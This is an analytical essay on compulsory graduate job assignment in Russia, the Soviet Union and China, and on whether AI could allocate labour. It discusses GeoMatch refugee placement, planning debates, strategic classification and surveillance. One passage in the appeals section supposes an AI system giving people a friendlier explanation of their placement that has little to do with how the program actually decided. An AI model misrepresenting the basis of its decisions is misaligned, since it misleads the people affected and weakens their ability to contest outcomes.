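Russia today has no general system of assignment. Vladimir Morozov, a columnist for the newspaper *Novye Vedomosti*, explained in September 2026 that the education law makes universities responsible for helping students find work, mainly through careers guidance. The usual way to tie a student to a post is targeted training, a contract under which the student receives support and agrees to work for a particular employer afterwards.

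The rules for doctors are stricter. The 2025 law requires medical graduates to work in the public sector and imposes heavy fines on those who refuse. It also affects residency, the specialist training that follows a medical degree. The business news site BFM.ru reported in August 2026 that residents on ordinary state-funded places now also have to sign a targeted contract if they receive a suitable job offer. Many avoid this by paying for the residency themselves.

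President Vladimir Putin said in June 2026 that the duty was not a return to Soviet distribution, because graduates choose the institution where they will work, according to the city news channel Moskva 24. That choice is a real difference from the Soviet system, in which a commission called students in and told them where to go. How much the choice matters depends on who decides whether an offer is suitable and how many offers a doctor can turn down.

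In August, leading medical universities reopened admissions because they had not filled their residencies. Govorit Moskva, a radio station, gave figures for six Moscow institutions that add up to 848 unfilled state-funded places, including 289 at Pirogov University and 198 at Sechenov University. That is about 4 per cent of the almost 20,000 such places in the whole country, a total given by Irina Petrova (2026) in *Число бюджетных мест в медицинских вузах в 2026 году увеличил Минздрав РФ*. Universities in St Petersburg, Novosibirsk and several other cities also had places left, so the full number of vacancies must have been higher.

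The health ministry called the reports incorrect because admissions had not finished. According to the teachers' newspaper *Uchitelskaya Gazeta*, the ministry said that 231 institutions had received 39,000 applications. That is nearly two for every place, but some doctors may have applied to several institutions, and extra applicants for dermatology do not fill places in less popular fields.

Alexei Kurinny, deputy chair of the Russian parliament's health committee, suggested that some doctors were waiting on purpose. According to a summary of his explanation on the news site Infox.ru, doctors who take a targeted place in the first round face a triple fine if they break the contract, while those who take a leftover place later face a single fine. A doctor who waits may lose the place to somebody else, so doctors have to guess what the others will do, as West Point cadets once did. If Kurinny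 is right, some of the places that were empty in August will have filled later, and the doctors who took them will find it cheaper to leave.

According to the state news site Vesti.ru, Olga Demicheva, a doctor on the president's human rights council, blamed "bonded" distribution but also low pay, paperwork and the risk of prosecution for medical errors. She said most future doctors tried to get into safer and more profitable fields, such as dermatology and plastic surgery. Low pay, paperwork and the risk of prosecution are older than the new rules, so they do less to explain why the universities had such trouble in 2026.

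School leavers do not seem to have lost interest in medicine. Competition for state-funded places on first medical degrees increased in 2026 and reached 40 applications per place at some universities, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. An 18-year-old may not worry much about a duty that begins six years later, and six years of degree fees cost far more than paying for a residency.

Some officials want to extend the duty. In June 2026 Vladimir Medinsky, an aide to Putin, proposed one for all state-funded students, so that the state would get a return on its spending. Experts quoted by BFM.ru warned that this would suit the modern labour market poorly and require major changes to the law and to how universities work. The labour minister, Anton Kotyakov, preferred targeted training. He told Vesti.ru that a duty limited to one sector could put young people off that sector, and the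 free residency places two months later gave his warning some support.

In September Regions.ru, a news site for the Moscow region, described a plan under which the state, when dividing its funded places among universities, would consider how many of their graduates find work. That would put the pressure on universities and leave graduates free to choose their jobs.

| Measure | Whom it affects | Status in autumn 2026 |
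|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | Students who sign a contract | Law |
| Work duty in medicine | Medical graduates, and residents on state-funded places who receive a suitable offer | Law, passed in 2025 |
| Work duty for everyone on a state-funded place | Students in all subjects | Proposal |
| Funding based partly on graduates' employment | Universities | Plan |

### What compulsion achieved and who paid for it

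Assignment gave graduates a first job immediately, which a market cannot promise. Chinese graduates under two-way selection had perhaps the best terms, because they could look for something better and still fall back on state assignment. To provide this security, their employers took on people they did not need, which hurt the employers and eventually everyone who used what they produced.

Assignment also sent people to places where few wanted to go. The best evidence is the shortage that followed the Chinese trial of 1985. Graduates bore most of the burden, so nobody had to ask whether a particular post justified that burden.

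If Zhao is right, assignment also meant that some businesses were never started. An engineer with too little to do in a state factory could not easily leave to start or join a private company. This loss was probably small in 1960, when the law left almost no room for private firms, but it was much larger by 1990.

Compulsion also works less well when people have other choices. Suppose a Russian residency costs 600,000 roubles in fees, and private clinics pay a doctor 40,000 roubles a month more than public hospitals do. A doctor who serves three years in a public hospital instead of paying the fees gives up 1.44 million roubles, so anyone who can borrow the fees has good reason to. The duty then falls on those who can't borrow, and the state can't assign the rest. It could close the paid route, at the risk that some people would give up medicine. It could also raise pay in public hospitals,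 but assignment has usually allowed governments to avoid that expense.

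## What AI would and would not change

No government seems to be using AI to order civilians into jobs. Armed forces and public agencies do use it to find people, screen them and suggest where they should work or live, but usually an official or the person concerned still decides.

### Advice and decisions

None of three AI tools for government recruitment and administration assigns anyone to a job. California's state jobs website has a tool that reads a job seeker's résumé and suggests kinds of state job that might suit them, which they can ignore (*Newsom Launches AI Tool to Match Californians' Skills With State Jobs*, 2026). The US Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, has about 12,000 users and so far only answers questions (Lacdan, *Army exceeds recruiting projections, revamps approach, harnesses AI*, 2026). The software company Salesforce says the Army's Human Resources Command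 has approved its AI agents for sensitive unclassified work (Terrill, *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*, 2026).

Using software to screen candidates comes closer to letting it decide. MeriTalk, a technology news site, reports that the Army had used an algorithm for four years to help determine which officers should go before selection boards. Early versions wrongly excluded more than 30 officers in one year, and the Army has since cut that to fewer than five a year. It is now trying AI on sergeants' promotion records, and may use similar tools to find soldiers with particular skills, such as a language, for assignments. The Army says people make the decisions and a team reviews each step. But if the reviewers miss a wrongful exclusion, the software has in effect made the decision, because the board never considers that officer.

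The programs that openly decide are much simpler. The British lottery for new doctors and the Italian program for transferring teachers both apply fixed rules that people wrote. Governments seem more willing to let a program decide when it follows such rules than when it has learned from data.

Refugee placement is the nearest thing to AI-run assignment. GeoMatch, a tool from the Immigration Policy Lab, a research group, recommends where in a country each refugee family should live, based on where its members are most likely to find work. Switzerland has used it since 2020 and an American resettlement agency since 2023, according to the Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch*. Placement officers make the final choice, and the refugees usually have little say.

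### The argument over planning and knowledge

Economists debated whether a central authority could replace a market long before AI. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally, because without private owners, machines and materials would have no real market prices. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them for goods in shortage and lowering them for goods in surplus.

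In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that the facts a planner needs are scattered among people who know their own circumstances, and that much of this knowledge changes quickly or is hard to put into words. For example, the Chinese university official who assigned 13 civil engineers to a unit that needed chemical engineers did not know what the unit needed, though people there did.

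In a market, nobody has to collect all this knowledge. A factory that badly needs a chemical engineer offers more money, and an engineer in another town can respond without knowing why the factory needs one. China's wage grid largely suppressed that signal.

Lange returned to the question in *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967, after his death. He wrote that he would now put the equations into an electronic computer and have the answer in less than a second, and he described the market as a calculating device from before the electronic age. This is a good answer to the objection that the calculations are too hard, but it does not address Hayek's question of where the numbers would come from.

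Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, and it lets a central office process far more of it. Their model has a headquarters and N local managers. Headquarters can handle the affairs of only K of them. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, and α is the share of that value (before the multiplier) that a manager could get alone. If the managers are alike and their knowledge can be passed on, central control is sure to produce more when

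λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 managers and α is 0.2. If headquarters can handle only ten of them, coordination has to multiply the value of effort twelvefold before the formula guarantees that central control is better. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite as early evidence Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain whose central computer system in the 1980s sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. They accept that some decisions may stay local, because machines have less data on rare situations and because the law or public opinion may require a human to decide.

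Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could instead decentralise decisions. Headquarters also has unspoken knowledge, for instance about marketing and supply chains, which AI could give to the owner of a single restaurant. AI is also spreading quickly, so individuals will have it as well as large organisations. Goldfarb has doubts about drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of the firm, though he leaves that question to others. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, grants that AI could in theory make central planning work but argues that even benign centralisation has economic and political drawbacks.

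These arguments rest mostly on evidence from companies, and the historical cases make it look doubtful that they extend to labour planning. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, managers do not lie, so headquarters has what a manager knows once AI can record it. Soviet directors often knew roughly how many engineers they needed but had good reasons to ask for more.

The other difficulty is that much of the data an AI planner would use comes from people making choices. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, describes market outcomes as a consequence of people choosing and acting. A planner could learn a lot from the wages that employers offer and the jobs that people leave. If it then assigned everyone to jobs at fixed wages, it would stop receiving those data, and its picture of what people and employers want would slowly go out of date.

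### Prediction

Kuhn's 1955 method already finds the best assignment of people to jobs, given a table of how well each person would do in each job. AI might help fill in that table, which neither Soviet nor Chinese planners could do.

GeoMatch uses a statistical model, trained on data from earlier refugees, to estimate each new arrival's chance of finding work in each place. A second program then solves a version of the assignment problem, choosing the placements with the highest total predicted employment without exceeding any place's quota.

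The best evidence that algorithmic matching works comes from a Swiss experiment reported in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026). Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly divided about 2,000 refugee cases into two groups. For one group, an algorithm recommended a canton, or region, to improve their chances of work. The other group got a recommendation drawn to resemble the existing procedure. Neither the placement officers nor the refugees knew which kind they had. The algorithm's recommendations raised employment at little cost and without changing how many refugees each canton took.

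This is much stronger evidence than the Army had for its own allocation program, which it tested mainly in simulations. But the Swiss program predicted only whether a refugee would have a job. It did not choose the job or judge whether it suited the person. An authority placing chemists in laboratories would need to predict how well each would do the work, which is much harder to measure than whether someone has a job.

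*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reviews published simulations in which placing refugees by algorithm raised their employment by 20 to 75 per cent, and warns that these estimates may be far too high. Like the Army's simulations, they use the program's own predictions to score its choices. Suppose a refugee has a 40 per cent chance of finding work in each of ten towns, so it makes no difference where she goes, but the model's estimates are off by about ten percentage points in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be around 55 per cent. A program that picks that town will appear to have improved her chances by more than a third, when it has not improved them at all. The Swiss trial avoids this problem because it counts people who actually found work.

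The algorithm also had unusually good data to learn from. Swiss officials had placed earlier refugees almost at random, so a difference in employment between two cantons mostly reflected the cantons. Soviet records would have been harder to learn from. If the best students chose first and went to Leningrad, good results there might be due to the city or to the students. An authority that wanted reliable predictions might have to assign some people by lottery and then wait years to see how they did, by which time some of the jobs would have changed.

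Prediction also does not help when the shortage is in training capacity. *The Army doesn't need volume anymore. Now it's looking for 'precise' recruits* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the US Army now wants recruits for specific jobs in drones, cyber operations and air defence. The Army has plenty of training places overall, but adding places for the most technical jobs will take several years, and some of those courses last two or three years.

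### What employers and applicants would still hide

The old planners could have got some of the information they lacked by asking for it. An AI system could interview the head of a work unit, read its orders and maintenance records, and find out that it worked with chemicals before anyone sent it 13 civil engineers. It could do this for every vacancy in the country, which no ministry had the staff to do. Nobody has tested this on a national scale, but current systems can already do each of these tasks. The U.S. Army already combines its personnel data into a central picture of shortages by occupation, according to its *Army deploys new data visualization tool to track talent and skill requirements*.

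A manager who wanted spare engineers would still ask for them, and could use his own AI to write a detailed and plausible case for every post. The authority might do better to check what the engineers he already has produce, since idle ones should leave few drawings. This check would work only until managers learned that the authority was counting drawings.

There is better evidence on applicants, from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs such as building a web page. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely each application fitted the job advertised. Before AI could write applications, one that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to finish the job. Once AI writing tools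 were common, tailoring no longer predicted who would finish.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which applications revealed nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often than before, and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. It fell even for letters that workers wrote without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters were written with it. Employers paid more attention to workers' records on the site, and Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed.

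The collapse of the signal is well established, but the evidence that it harms able workers comes from a simulation. Employers on Freelancer.com could also judge applicants by their work records. New graduates have no work record, so losing the signal would matter more for a system that places people in their first jobs.

It could rely instead on supervised tests, as the American services do. A simulated workshop with an AI examiner might cover far more jobs than the services' hands-on tests did, at much lower cost. Test designers would still have to show that the scores predicted performance on the job.

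AI could also ask people what they want in more detail than a ranked list allows. An applicant's own AI could then work out which answers would get the best result. Under West Point's 2020 rules, cadets had to guess what their classmates would do, and a cadet with a good AI adviser would have guessed better than one without. Under the rules that replaced them, the best advice would have been to answer honestly. That protection depends on a procedure simple enough for someone to prove that lying doesn't help, which may be impossible if a system infers people's wishes from a long conversation.

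### When people learn the rule

Computer scientists call the study of this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for accepting people, and a "Contestant", who can spend money or effort to change what the Jury sees. In the paper's example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, and starts admitting pupils on that basis. Parents can then improve their children's chances by buying an attic full of books that nobody reads.

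Suppose an authority finds that graduates with at least 100 hours of laboratory experience do well in research posts, and announces that it will give such posts to anyone with 100 hours in their logbook. A post is worth 40 to each graduate, and getting a supervisor to sign for an hour that nobody worked costs 1. Anyone with between 60 and 100 real hours will then buy enough false hours to reach 100. After the announcement, a logbook showing 100 hours may reflect only 61 hours of real experience.

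The authority can allow for this by raising the requirement to 140 hours. Graduates with fewer than 100 real hours would have to buy more than 40, which costs more than the post is worth, so the rule again selects the right people. Hardt and colleagues show how to find such rules from data when the costs of cheating have a simple structure, as they do here. With more complex costs, finding even a roughly optimal rule can be too hard for any known efficient method. Designing a rule that people cannot game can therefore be computationally hard, even though matching people to jobs is not.

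The stricter rule works well for the authority, but a graduate with 105 real hours, whom the authority wanted all along, now has to buy 35 false ones and loses most of the benefit. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that defences of this kind generally help the institution at the expense of the people it judges. Connections make matters worse. If a graduate's uncle runs a laboratory and false hours cost her half as much, she can get in under the stricter rule with 61 real hours, while a graduate without connections who has 95 cannot.

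Some field evidence suggests that planning for manipulation helps. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in Kenya in which researchers paid people according to how they used their smartphones, giving them a reason to change their habits. Rules that accounted for how hard each habit was to fake did substantially better than ordinary machine learning.

The authority could also keep its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* adds that secrecy can make an authority's predictions less accurate, and identifies conditions under which openness is better.

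Another defence is to change the rule as people adapt. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) notes that online platforms can react to their users almost instantly. A labour authority could quickly see that logbooks had filled up, but it would need years to learn whether the people who filled them were good at their jobs.

According to Herald Economy's *실업급여 구직활동 ‘마일리지’로 바뀐다…9월 반복수급자부터 시범* (2026), South Korea planned a pilot from September for people who repeatedly claim unemployment benefit. They would earn points for activities such as interviews and training, with more points for harder ones, and would get their benefit automatically on reaching a target. AI would be used to detect faked activity, but it will have more trouble identifying people who attend real interviews for jobs they do not want.

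Some responses to a rule are welcome, as when some Soviet students studied harder because those with the best marks chose their jobs first. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), which looks at people asking AI how to satisfy a decision rule, separates changes that make someone better qualified from those that only appear to, and assumes that real improvement usually takes more effort. If the authority tested what graduates could do in a laboratory, the easiest way to pass might be to learn the work.

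### Who sets the objective

A program that matched all the chemists in China to posts would not give anyone a job as a favour to their father. The class adviser could not have passed over his best student if a program had made the assignments. Reducing favouritism looks like one of the most useful changes AI might make, though the evidence comes from past use of fixed rules, not from tests of AI.

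People would still have to choose what the program maximises. The agencies that use GeoMatch choose which outcomes count as success, and in Switzerland that outcome is employment within three years. A family's preference for living near relatives doesn't count unless officials add it to the rules. The choice matters just as much when assigning jobs. Suppose a very good doctor would save five more lives a year than an average one in a city hospital, and three more in a village clinic. A program set to save the most lives would send her to the city, while one set to narrow the gap between city and village would send her to the village.

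A class adviser could favour one student at a time, but an official who sets the weights can favour a whole province, ministry or social group, and nobody affected may notice. Powerful families could also ask that official for favours. For example, a rule that exempts graduates with "essential research commitments in the capital" could be written to help a few dozen particular people.

People would also start doing favours through the records that go into the program, as in the example of the uncle's laboratory. If a Belarusian firm asked for its owner's niece by name, AI would process the request like any other.

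Assignments made by AI would be easier to check than those made by a class adviser, because the program can be rerun. Auditors could run it again with the names removed, or change one fact about a graduate and see whether she was still assigned to Beijing. They could also keep a record of every change to the weights and who ordered it. But auditors need access to the program and independence from the government that sets its objective, and neither the Soviet nor the Chinese planners had to answer to independent auditors.

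### Closer surveillance

Soviet graduates could evade assignment by hiding their degrees or finding a director who would not ask for their papers. A system that compared university, payroll and address records could find these graduates quickly, and might also detect sham marriages and firms that exist only on paper. It would expose more evasion but also produce false alarms.

Suppose 2,000 of the 98,000 graduates whom Belarus assigned in 2024 cheated, and an AI system caught 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 1,800 cheats and 1,920 honest people. Each would need a proper investigation, and some of the honest ones would have to prove that their marriages were genuine.

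Tighter control would also change what people do before they become subject to assignment. The threat of placement already drives some young Belarusians abroad. Suppose 1,000 school leavers a year take state-funded places, and 80 per cent of them eventually do their assigned work. If surveillance raised that share to 95 per cent but led 200 school leavers to study abroad instead, 760 would serve rather than 800.

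A system that monitored people at work might also catch graduates like the Belarusian engineer who stopped trying after six months. It could measure her hours and output, but these would not easily show whether she was lazy or in the wrong job, and she would learn what was being measured. If the system made leaving impossible, the authority would also lose a useful sign that a post might be bad. When so many of the teachers assigned to the mountains of Sichuan failed to turn up, officials had good reason to ask what was wrong with the posts.

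### Reasons and appeals

Unlike most Chinese officials, an AI system could explain every assignment and answer questions about it, at any hour and in any language. It could also tell people what would have changed the result, for instance that better German would have led it to recommend Zurich. Anyone with access to the program could check this by changing that one fact and running it again.

Many people would dislike the true reason for their placement. An optimising program places people partly according to what everybody else can do, so the reason is often that someone else needed the better place more or was more useful in it. In the example of the three recruits, the best mechanic became a clerk because the other two would have been much worse clerks. An AI system could also produce a friendlier explanation that had little to do with how the matching program worked. The Italian court's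 demand for a readable legal rule guards against that, but a model that has learned thousands of small patterns from data contains no such rule.

There is some evidence that these tools make decisions harder to challenge. In *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoğlu and colleagues (2026) studied the Dutch version of GeoMatch, which recommends where among 35 regions refugees should look for work. They concluded that refugees and reception officers had become less able to contest automated decisions, and argued that the government should reconsider using the tool until it has dealt with the ethical problems. They based this on a close reading of documents, many obtained through freedom of information requests. They did not count appeals before and after the tool was introduced, so the size of the effect is unknown.

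Officers lost influence too. An officer who overrules the computer and turns out to be wrong has to explain herself, but one who agrees with it does not, so the computer's advice can in practice become the decision.

AI could make appeals quicker, because it can read every letter and medical report in full. But an appeal does little good unless somebody has the authority to change the result and another post to offer. It is also unclear whether people would feel heard by a machine. The students in the 1990 experiment on scheduling targets valued having a say, but they were commenting to a person.

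### Whether AI should decide

The case for AI-run allocation is strongest where the state already assigns people. An authority decides where refugees in Switzerland, soldiers in training and new doctors in Britain go, and the alternative to AI is a busy official or a lottery. The Swiss trial shows that better recommendations can benefit such people without new compulsion.

Supporters can also argue from the historical record. The old systems placed people using a job title, an average mark and a reference full of stock phrases. AI could use far more information about both the person and the post. It could consider everyone together, which individual job seekers cannot do, and so avoid sending 500 people after the same ten vacancies. It could also review assignments every year. A Chinese engineer in the wrong job in 1985 might stay there until he retired. An AI system could detect within months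 that such an engineer had nothing to do and find him a better job.

But most of these benefits do not need compulsion. If an AI system predicts which job would suit someone, it can recommend that job, and she will apply if she agrees. An order makes a difference only if she disagrees. In that case, either the system is wrong about what she wants, or the state wants her in a place she would not choose. Better prediction therefore weakens one of the old arguments for assignment, that planners had to match people and posts because nobody else had information about both.

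*Refugee Labor Market Integration at Scale* found that a German programme of intensive job-search support, without assignment, nearly doubled the rate at which Ukrainian refugees moved into work. It found no sign that the programme took jobs from other unemployed people. The effect was weaker for refugees from other countries, especially women. The German and Swiss studies measured different things, so they cannot show which approach has the larger effect.

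Some posts would remain unpopular, because no algorithm can make a village in Gansu more attractive. The rural hospitals theorem applies to an AI system as much as to any other. The US Army has more data on its jobs and people than most employers, but *Written Statement LTG Brian Eifler* describes how it still fills its priority occupations by offering recruits money and other incentives. A government could use AI to find the people who would mind a remote post least, but if they learned that their tolerance got them worse postings, they would soon complain as much as everyone else.

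Mistakes would also spread further, because a national system would make the same mistake everywhere, whereas thousands of class advisers each made their own. This happened in the American armed services, which used a faulty scoring formula from 1976 to 1980. They noticed the error partly because they had older tests to compare. After ten years of AI allocation, there might be no comparison group of people who had found their own jobs.

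The political objection is harder to test and probably more serious. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that central control of the economy can lead to central control of politics, and that people may have less reason to develop their own skills. Dingxin Zhao describes how job assignment helped control Chinese students before 1989, which suggests how economic control could become political control. An AI system that could read every student's messages and assign every student's job would give a government much more control than university officials had then. The students' main protection in the 1980s was that other employers had begun to hire, and better software would not replace that protection.
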